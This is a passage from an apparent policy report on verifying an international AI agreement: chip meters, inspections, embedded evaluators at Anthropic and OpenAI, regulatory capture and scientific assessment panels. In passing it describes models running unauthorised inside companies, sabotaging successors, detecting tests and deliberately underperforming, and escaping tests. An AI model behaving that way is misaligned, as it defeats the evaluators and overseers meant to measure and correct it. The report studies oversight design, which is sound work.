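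A secure meter on each chip would help show whether members are really participating. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. A secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, meters would be common between 2032 and 2034. A few governments could insist on such meters while chipmaking remains concentrated, but Ansari thinks that concentration could erode as early as 2032 or last until about 2036.

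Proof of training would work more like an audit. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used. An inspector picks two copies, repeats the training between them and checks that it produces the later one. Nobody has yet made the method both secure and efficient enough for the largest models, and it can't reveal a training run on chips the inspector doesn't know about.

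A government could also attack the meters in its own chips. Ansari argues that altering thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive, and that a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture is a greater danger. The proposed standard is therefore tamper evidence, as at the IAEA, where an inspector must be able to tell if somebody has broken a seal. China would still have to accept American-designed chips containing a monitoring device, and it has some reason to fear that the device would do more than meter the chips.

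Until better devices exist, a treaty would have to rely heavily on people. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, combined with intelligence gathering, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They would also let the United States and China check each other independently. The Soviet and Iraqi cases support this mixture, since defectors supplied crucial information in both. But no one can control when a defection happens, and Pasechnik's came after sixteen years.

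### Signs that participation is nominal

A body can often see that a member is starting to participate only on paper before it can prove a violation. Late or missing reports are the easiest sign to spot. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been supposed to submit yearly declarations about their laboratories since 1987, but for decades fewer than half did.

Lateness can also mean that a small ministry has too few staff. In July 2026 Canada, the EU and three other countries proposed that the Ozone Secretariat make information available by 30 September each year on which parties had failed to report their data. India objected that publishing the names of non-compliant countries could be seen as punitive, and many delegations wanted the emphasis on financial and technical help, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. These concerns are fair for a poor country with two ozone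 officials, but they are a weak excuse for a major AI developer, which could assign a dozen people to the report.

Refused visits are a more serious sign, especially when the refusals continue after the stated reason no longer applies. Russia and the United States paused their New START inspections because of COVID-19. Russia then refused to reschedule them, and the commission responsible for settling disputes did not meet after October 2021. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States did not formally declare Russia in non-compliance until January 2023. Those fifteen months are longer than the gap between the leading AI developers and their nearest rivals, so an AI body would need to set a date after which a postponed visit counts as refused.

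Figures that nobody can check are the hardest sign to interpret. Governments reported almost no CFC-11 production for years, and the reports looked like success until atmospheric measurements contradicted them. An AI body should therefore record how it knows each figure and separate training totals that inspectors have confirmed from those that companies have only submitted. If the share of a member's figures that inspectors have confirmed stays near zero while its number of chips grows, the body has grounds to demand a visit.

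The demand needs a penalty to enforce it. In November 2025, the Montreal Protocol's parties suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs, a group of CFC substitutes, with other members. This was the first suspension of its kind under the treaty. North Korea remains a party, so the treaty's membership is still universal.

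## Getting technical knowledge: staff, access and independence

Penalties and visits help only if inspectors understand what they find. For that, an AI body has to learn things from the developers that nobody outside can observe:

- what unreleased models can do, since companies often use a new model internally before the public sees it;
- how companies train their models, which determines how much capability a given amount of computing buys, and so whether a compute threshold still works;
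- what has gone wrong, because a company may be the only witness when a model escapes from a test;
- how far AI is speeding up AI research, and therefore how soon the body's tests and rules will be out of date.

If AI progress doubled in speed, a test that would have stayed useful for two years would stay useful for about one. A body that reviewed its list of major developers every three months would need to review it every six weeks.

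Testing a finished model just before release answers few of these questions. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could run without permission inside the company, or sabotage its successor, long before release. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Apollo says that the Hugging Face attack arose too early in development for tests of a final version to have caught it. Apollo tests models for deception and so has an interest in wider access, but the chronology supports its claim. Regulators usually have even less access to the evidence. They cannot observe developers' capabilities directly and have to rely on public scores, audits, incident reports and the press (Dave, Truong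 and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026).

### Expertise and access

An international AI governance body needs both access to evidence and the expertise to assess it. With only one of them, it can reach badly wrong conclusions.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part on automated research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR had good reason to distrust such answers because, in a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. An official without that background could have accepted the report.

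*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. By that estimate, an inspector who used the poll figure to measure the company's progress would have overstated the acceleration about sixfold.

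The opposite problem arises when an expert can't see the evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, added that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, a conclusion no analyst could have reached from the public wording.

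Evaluators also need expertise in the kind of system they are testing. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if the software around it is better, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A specialist who knows how to test a chatbot may therefore underestimate what the same model can do as an agent.

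### Permanent staff, rotating inspectors, secondees and contractors

The OPCW rotates its staff, who get no permanent contracts and can normally serve for at most seven years. Governments wanted to avoid a permanent bureaucracy, share the jobs among more countries and keep bringing in people with recent experience of chemical plants and weapons.

Under such a limit, about one employee in seven leaves every year even if nobody resigns early, and the average employee has worked at the organization for three and a half years. The rule hurt the OPCW most by removing staff who had knowledge that universities do not teach. Few people have handled leaking mustard-gas shells, for example, and national armies were losing these specialists too. Members later let the director-general extend some contracts and rehire some former inspectors.

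An AI body would lose less technical knowledge through a service limit, because so much of that knowledge goes out of date. Someone who joined in December 2019 would have started when GPT-2 was among the best language models. A long-serving inspector's advantage is knowing how companies behave, such as which kinds of delay have come before a concealed problem. The limit also makes inspectors think about their next employer, and the companies they inspect pay best.

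The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets some of the benefit of rotation without making experienced staff leave. It stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants and normally moves them after seven years at most, but they can spend a whole career at the Commission. An AI body could do the same with much shorter postings, perhaps a year or two at each developer.

Permanent staff need continual training. New IAEA inspectors usually arrive with a technical degree and work experience, then take an introductory course of about three months, which includes a practice inspection at a nuclear facility. Later courses cover particular instruments and types of plant. Much of this material stays valid for years because the physical properties of uranium do not change. An AI body would have to rewrite its course every few months and have existing staff retake it.

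The quickest way to get expertise is to use secondees, who are staff lent by governments or companies. UNSCOM, the UN commission that oversaw the destruction of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991, relied heavily on specialists whom governments lent and paid, and was able to start inspecting within about two months. But in early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, as Iraq had long alleged. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees.

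Secondees from AI companies would have the same divided loyalty, although nuclear operators have successfully lent staff for peer inspections. Company secondees could safely teach the body's staff how developers train a model, but they should not judge their own employer or a competitor.

Outside contractors can grow quickly if somebody pays them. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consultancy Accenture to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's main business is helping other organisations use AI, so it has a lot to lose from a quarrel with a leading developer. Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding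 its own independent evaluator* (2026). The company has a target date of 15 December for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, EconoTimes reports.

American drug companies already help pay for their own regulation, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides who reviews their drugs. Since 1992 the companies have paid the FDA yearly fees and a fee for each major application, which was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on reviewing medicines, and typical review times have fallen from about two years to about one.

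In return, the FDA accepted deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data, but the worry is reasonable, because a regulator that needs its fees renewed has a reason to keep the companies that pay them happy. An AI levy could avoid this incentive if a treaty or law fixed the amount and made no promises to companies about speed. If six companies each paid $50 million a year, the levy would raise $300 million a year, more than three times the budget of the best-funded national AI institute.

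### What the national institutes can afford

An international body would probably start by drawing on national institutes, which already test models. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI and a network of such institutes that recognise one another's evidence. The institutes' resources vary a lot.

| Institute | Staff | Money | Pay for technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million a year (2025–26) | £65,000 to £145,000 |
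| CAISI, United States | A few dozen (2025) | Up to $10 million from Congress (fiscal 2026) | Up to about $197,000 |
| EU AI Office | About 125 (2025), with 36 in the evaluation unit (August 2026) | Part of the Commission's budget | Roughly €50,000 to €80,000 for contract specialists |

In 2025 Anthropic typically advertised research engineer jobs at $300,000 to $700,000 a year, excluding shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Matching those awards for 100 people would cost $150 million, well over the British institute's budget.

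The British institute has still hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so pay isn't decisive for everyone. It could offer them a chance to influence government and early access to several companies' models, which no single company can offer. Philanthropists also pay for expertise. According to its list of updates, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, around seven times what Congress set aside for CAISI for a year.

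A UN-style body would find hiring harder still. A mid-career specialist on the UN pay scale in New York or Geneva earns very roughly $150,000, free of national tax. The International Monetary Fund sets its own higher scale because it competes with banks for economists, and an AI body's founders could do the same. Governments that pay their own officials less may resent the higher salaries, but the body doesn't need many people on that scale.

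METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of how many specialists the body would need. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), or about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. Answering four questions of that size at six developers every quarter would take about 57 specialists, and ten developers would take nearly 100. The British institute has about that many, but the EU's evaluation unit does not.

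### What outside assessors could see in late 2026

METR's access to Anthropic grew in steps. METR says the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews for a review in October 2025. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, then approved which non-public facts METR could publish.

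In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they find, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides whether a fact falls into one of them.

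The first major product of this closer access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa reports that they neither asked to try the unreleased models nor were allowed to. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's overall capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

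Most of the team estimated that the pace of progress had increased by a factor of about two, partly because of evidence that readers can't see. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. An outsider with only the published numbers could reasonably believe that progress had hardly accelerated or that its pace had nearly tripled. A treaty body would set very different schedules for revising its rules depending on which it believed.

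Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, since publishing methods for faster AI research would speed up the race. But Anthropic alone decides what is too dangerous to publish, and it profits from secrecy whether or not the information is dangerous. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why an assessor's word is a poor substitute for the evidence itself. Financial auditors check accounts against accepted rules, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and they need to see one another's evidence to develop one.

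A company can also reduce an evaluator's access partway through a review. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

OpenAI instead announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. OpenAI's descriptions of the agreements appear in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares the four organisations' terms with METR's at Anthropic.

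| Assessor | Company | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks across the company, using internal tools | Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI pre-approves the employees it can talk to freely |
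| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

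Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models, and Transluce says their access is not comparable to an employee's. The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because many of the risks that justify sending people inside a company come from those models. Under the terms Transluce lists, OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the unredacted findings, but no government will.

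The right to disclose a company's refusals is worth copying from these agreements into a treaty. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the pilot. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If a treaty body published the requests companies refused, members could see where a company was becoming less open, even if they never saw the withheld information.

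All five arrangements depend on the companies' consent. A body that enforces limits needs a right of access in national law, such as the EU AI Office's power to examine models, so that a developer can't end an inspection when it becomes awkward.

### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

An overseer with legal power can still fall behind technically, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA has never employed enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so for decades it appointed individual engineers at manufacturers to do some of the checking. In 2009 it let Boeing choose and manage these engineers. Within a decade about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing certification work on the FAA's behalf, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

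MCAS, the system that contributed to both crashes, automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. An early version could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees each time it activated. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The system relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly if that sensor failed. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and key FAA staff didn't learn how powerful MCAS had become. The agency also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

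In a 2016 company survey of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. These employees had the expertise and access that the FAA lacked, but their careers depended on managers who wanted the aircraft certified on time.

Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. After the first crash, an FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the system. The FAA left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded assessment of AI may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on decisions.

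Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each employee who works on its behalf, and manufacturers have to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The law also penalises managers who interfere with these employees, and it limits what the FAA can delegate on new safety-critical features until it has reviewed them itself. But in February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation. The FAA had also taken back from Boeing the job of issuing each new MAX's final safety certificate, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume this in alternate weeks.

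An AI body will have to delegate some work, since developers run far more tests than any inspectorate could repeat. It can at least appoint the people who report to it and protect them from dismissal. The American rule that restricts delegating work on new features in aviation would leave less to delegate in AI, because almost everything an AI inspector cares about is new.

### Assessors who depend on the companies

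An overseer can come to serve the interests of those it oversees, a problem known as capture, without bribery or even bad faith. Anthropic compares METR's team with the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners are a mixed precedent. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked finance professor David Beim why it had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found that its staff deferred too much to the banks, and one person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job.

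METR has close ties to the industry it assesses. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. During the autumn assessment, one member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it would fail the independence rules for accountants, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

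These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and in November it publicly disagreed with the company over the early warning threshold and described what the company had redacted. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Gyges's claim. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. This is probably a more serious pressure than money, because an assessor can do without one company's funding more easily than without its evidence.

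OpenAI's assessors also have conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even honest staff may find it hard to write a damning report about a company that they know might offer to buy their employer.

OpenAI's agreements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. American law similarly makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a paid job with a bank they recently examined. A year might be enough for an AI body too, since an inspector's inside knowledge of a company's methods would be largely out of date by then. The body would need to pay people during that year, or it would struggle to recruit. It could also send a second team, chosen separately, to check a sample of the first team's conclusions. That costs more, but a company would then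 have to win over two groups with no reason to protect each other.

### Secrets that members will not share with one another

Unlike METR and the FAA, an international body has staff from countries that spy on one another, and the evidence those staff need could help a rival build better AI.

AI companies can refuse to give technical information even to friendly governments. In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. If Anthropic will not show these details to the parliament of an ally, it is unlikely to volunteer them to an inspectorate with Chinese staff. American export rules could also stop it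 from sharing them, because they treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

Weapons inspectors have faced this problem before. In December 2002, Iraq submitted a weapons declaration of about 12,000 pages. The Security Council's five permanent members received the full text, but the ten elected members received an edited version because the original contained information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The permanent members already had nuclear weapons, so they learned little from the full text. With AI, however, the members most able to understand a secret training method would also gain the most from copying it.

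Governments can also reject particular inspectors. The IAEA needs a state's agreement before it assigns an inspector to that state. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its agreement for several inspectors, and the agency said it had lost about a third of its most experienced inspectors there. An AI body should expect the United States and China to veto each other's nationals. Hiring only from neutral countries would avoid these vetoes, but relatively few frontier specialists come from those countries, and many of them work for American companies.

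American and Russian arms inspectors accepted tight supervision. Under START I, each side could keep inspectors permanently at certain missile factories, where they checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a missile covered by the treaty. The US agency that trained American inspectors also escorted the Russian ones, Wasil and colleagues note. Inspectors could count what left the factory without learning how to make it. AI inspectors could similarly watch chips entering and leaving a data centre, but counting chips would reveal little about what a model can do.

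Measuring a secret object without revealing it is harder. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. They developed an "information barrier", a device that measured the contents of a sealed container and showed only a green or red light. This let inspectors confirm the owner's declaration without learning the weapon's design. The three parties demonstrated the idea but never put it into regular use.

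An AI version could let Chinese and American testers prepare dangerous-capability tests together, run them on the developer's computers and receive only the scores. Neither side would see the model's weights or the developer's training methods. The testers would still need proof that the developer had supplied the model it uses in practice, and a model that detected the test might deliberately perform below its ability. To reduce both risks, the testers could choose at random among the models running that day and mix the test tasks into ordinary work.

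The body should also hold as few secrets as possible. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems again in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A body holding the unreleased results of every major developer would attract far more capable attackers, including its own members' intelligence services. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a government ask inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on the government's own premises, so the agency never holds a copy. Inspectors at AI companies could likewise leave the evidence locked at the company and take away only their conclusions and a record of what they examined. If another member disputed the result, a second team could return to the same evidence.

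## Keeping the scientific assessment current

Governments need the evidence about AI in a form they can use, which means a shared account of what the systems can do, how they fail and how well safeguards work. A government that disputes the account will dispute any rule that rests on it. The account also goes out of date, so an AI body has to treat it as a product with a delivery schedule. Its founders must decide how often it appears, who writes it and whether governments can change the text. Older bodies made very different choices:

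| Assessment | Interval | Who writes it | What governments control |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC climate reports | Five to seven years | Volunteer scientists | The outline and every line of the summaries |
| Montreal Protocol technology panel | Yearly, with a full assessment every four years | Engineers and other specialists, many from industry | The questions and many nominations, but not the text |
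| Influenza vaccine selection | Six months | Experts from a few reference laboratories | Nothing in the advice, though each country decides whether to follow it |
| Biological Weapons Convention reviews | About five years | Government delegations | Everything, by consensus |

### Texts that governments approve

Governments agree on the outline of an IPCC report, nominate authors and comment on drafts. Their delegates also approve the summary, while scientists in the room reject wording that the evidence does not support. In August 2021 the delegates approved a summary stating that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet, which made it hard for any delegation at later climate talks to argue that the cause of warming was still in doubt.

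Government approval of IPCC reports takes time and sometimes removes content. The 2021 report covered only papers that journals had accepted by the end of that January, and the last report in the same cycle came out in March 2023. One full report from 2014 includes charts that group emissions by countries' income, but governments deleted them from its summary. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic to reach a compromise.

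Governments can also approve a text and later refuse to endorse it. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report.

The Biological Weapons Convention gives governments even more control, and it has kept up poorly with science. In June 2012 researchers showed how to use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place, which soon made gene editing much cheaper. The convention's previous review conference had ended six months earlier, and the next did not meet until November 2016. Members discussed new science at yearly meetings between the conferences, but those meetings could not make decisions. The ninth conference ended in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tenth does not have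 to meet until 2027.

The ninth conference set up a working group whose tasks included designing a standing mechanism for reviewing science. Members disagreed about whether to let every state send an expert or have a small group write the reports. In December 2024 they nearly adopted a package that included the mechanism but could not reach consensus, and the group's deadline at the end of 2025 passed without a mechanism. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a Scientific Advisory Board, now of 25 experts, since the 1990s. The board advises the OPCW's director-general, so it can report without every member's agreement.

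### Yearly advice from people who know the industry

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to reassess their controls at least every four years with the help of experts. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel tells them whether industry can replace a chemical, how soon and at what cost. The panel also reports every year and answers specific questions, such as how much money the Multilateral Fund needs.

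The advice had an early effect. The 1987 treaty required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1989 experts concluded that it was technically feasible to cut this use by at least 95% by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out these CFCs completely by then.

Many of the panel's specialists have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals, so they know which substitutes work outside the laboratory. Because they may also profit from the panel's conclusions, the panel makes members disclose their interests and has them work alongside specialists from governments and universities.

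An AI body could ask a similar panel narrow questions, such as how much training compute a developer now needs to reach a particular dangerous capability. Yearly answers were fast enough for refrigerants, which take years to bring to market, but would often be too slow for AI.

### How the influenza network meets its deadline

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run an influenza network since 1952. About 150 laboratories in some 130 countries test patient samples year-round. They send selected viruses to a few reference laboratories, including ones in Atlanta, London, Melbourne, Tokyo and Beijing. Scientists there read the viruses' genes and check whether antibodies against the current vaccine strains still recognise them.

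Experts from these laboratories recommend vaccine strains twice a year, in February for the northern hemisphere's next winter and in September for the southern hemisphere's. Manufacturers need about six months to make the vaccine, so a late recommendation would delay the doses. National regulators usually follow the recommendation, although governments do not vote on it.

Even six months between reviews can be too long. In February 2014 the experts kept the existing vaccine strain for H3N2, one of the main types of seasonal flu. Laboratories noticed a changed H3N2 virus in late March. In September the experts recommended a better match for the southern hemisphere's vaccine, but manufacturers had already made the northern one. The changed virus dominated the following American winter, and the vaccine cut the risk of illness by only about 19%. In 2019 the experts delayed their H3N2 choice by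 a month because the viruses were changing, which gave them newer data but left manufacturers less time.

Each winter, researchers measure how well the vaccine worked, so everyone finds out whether the experts chose well. Governments can trust the network because of its record, so they have less need to approve its text.

### Why Indonesia stopped sharing viruses

The network depends on countries sharing their virus samples. Indonesia stopped sharing its samples in early 2007, after its officials learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from one of the country's viruses. Under WHO guidance from 2005, laboratories were to ask the country of origin before passing a virus on, but nobody had asked Indonesia. The network badly needed Indonesian samples because H5N1 bird flu had killed more people there than anywhere else.

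The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesia was giving away viruses that companies would turn into vaccines it could not afford. At the time, the world could make enough seasonal flu vaccine for fewer than one person in ten, and rich countries had signed contracts for early supplies in a pandemic. Indonesia claimed ownership of the viruses under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises a country's rights over its genetic resources. It sent out only a few samples over the next few years.

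The refusal put other countries at risk, because the network could not properly track how the virus was changing in the country with the most deaths. But the 2009 swine flu pandemic showed that the complaint was fair. Mexico shared its samples, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine. The WHO eventually delivered about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

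In May 2011, after four years of negotiation, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to share viruses with pandemic potential, and companies that use the network agreed to pay a combined $28 million or so a year, half of the network's estimated running costs. A vaccine manufacturer must also sign a contract with the WHO before it receives one of these viruses. In the contract, it makes at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced and reserving at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices. These contracts bind the companies directly, even though the framework isn't a treaty.

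No influenza pandemic has tested the contracts yet, and some countries have still held back samples. In 2018 The New York Times reported that China had not given American laboratories samples of H7N9, another bird flu, for more than a year. The contracts apply to physical samples, but a company can now make some vaccines from a gene sequence published online.

An AI body could copy part of this bargain. Indonesia had the viruses but lacked the vaccine, whereas leading AI companies have both the evidence about new models and the models themselves. The body can't get evidence from those companies by offering them access to AI, so it would have to compel them to share it or offer something else they need, such as early warning of attacks.

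The bargain would work better for governments without frontier developers, because they can see harms that the developers miss. In its preliminary report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. The panel also notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Governments could send incident reports and local test results in return for early access to models for defence and a share of a levy on developers. Developers would have to commit to these terms in advance, because they are unlikely to give up scarce computing power during an emergency.

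### Why the International AI Safety Report added updates

AI has two regular scientific reports but no equivalent of the February influenza meeting. Governments commissioned the older report, the International AI Safety Report, at the 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and its writers had to supplement it within nine months.

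Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that one publication a year was too slow for a field that could change significantly within months or even weeks. They therefore began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first two came out on 15 October and 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

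The October update covered several large changes. The report's leaders wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that models that reason step by step were recent in January, but millions of people were using them daily by October. In a year, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from 18 minutes to more than two hours. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, models from early 2024 scored below 5%, and the best models of August 2025 scored about 26%.

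The November update dealt with safeguards. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) wrote that developers had better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but that it was often uncertain how well these measures prevented harm.

The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 and describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The edition also reports that models now recognise more often when they are being tested.

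More frequent reports only partly solve this problem. They let ministers learn about discoveries sooner, but they can't supply evidence that nobody has collected. The 2026 edition therefore adds scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Governments can use these to plan before the evidence arrives, and readers can later check whether the forecasts were right.

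The writers had full discretion over the content of the 2026 edition. An advisory panel, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave technical feedback but could not veto anything. China nominated a panel member but the United States did not. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the report, so it benefited from American companies' knowledge without the US government's backing.

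### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel in 2025 to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a yearly report, without telling governments which policies to adopt. The panel can also issue briefs on particular subjects between reports. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Two come from the United States and two from China.

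The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members on 12 February 2026 in a recorded vote that the United States requested, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. The panel therefore has wide support, but not from the United States, which has authority over most of the leading AI developers.

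The members first met in March and published their preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the UN's Global Dialogue. By then they had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. No government approved the text. The members affirmed that they broadly agreed with it, but they did not each have to endorse every point.

The report finds that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument but finds little evidence about how well they work. The panel also says that scientists have a poor understanding of how much AI could help non-state groups deliberately cause a pandemic.

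The UN report isn't a fully independent check on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN report with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN report also cites the safety report for the evidence dilemma and several other findings. A government that distrusts either report could easily dismiss both.

Much of the criticism of the panel concerns who can influence it. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Negotiators widely agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly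 for large American ones.

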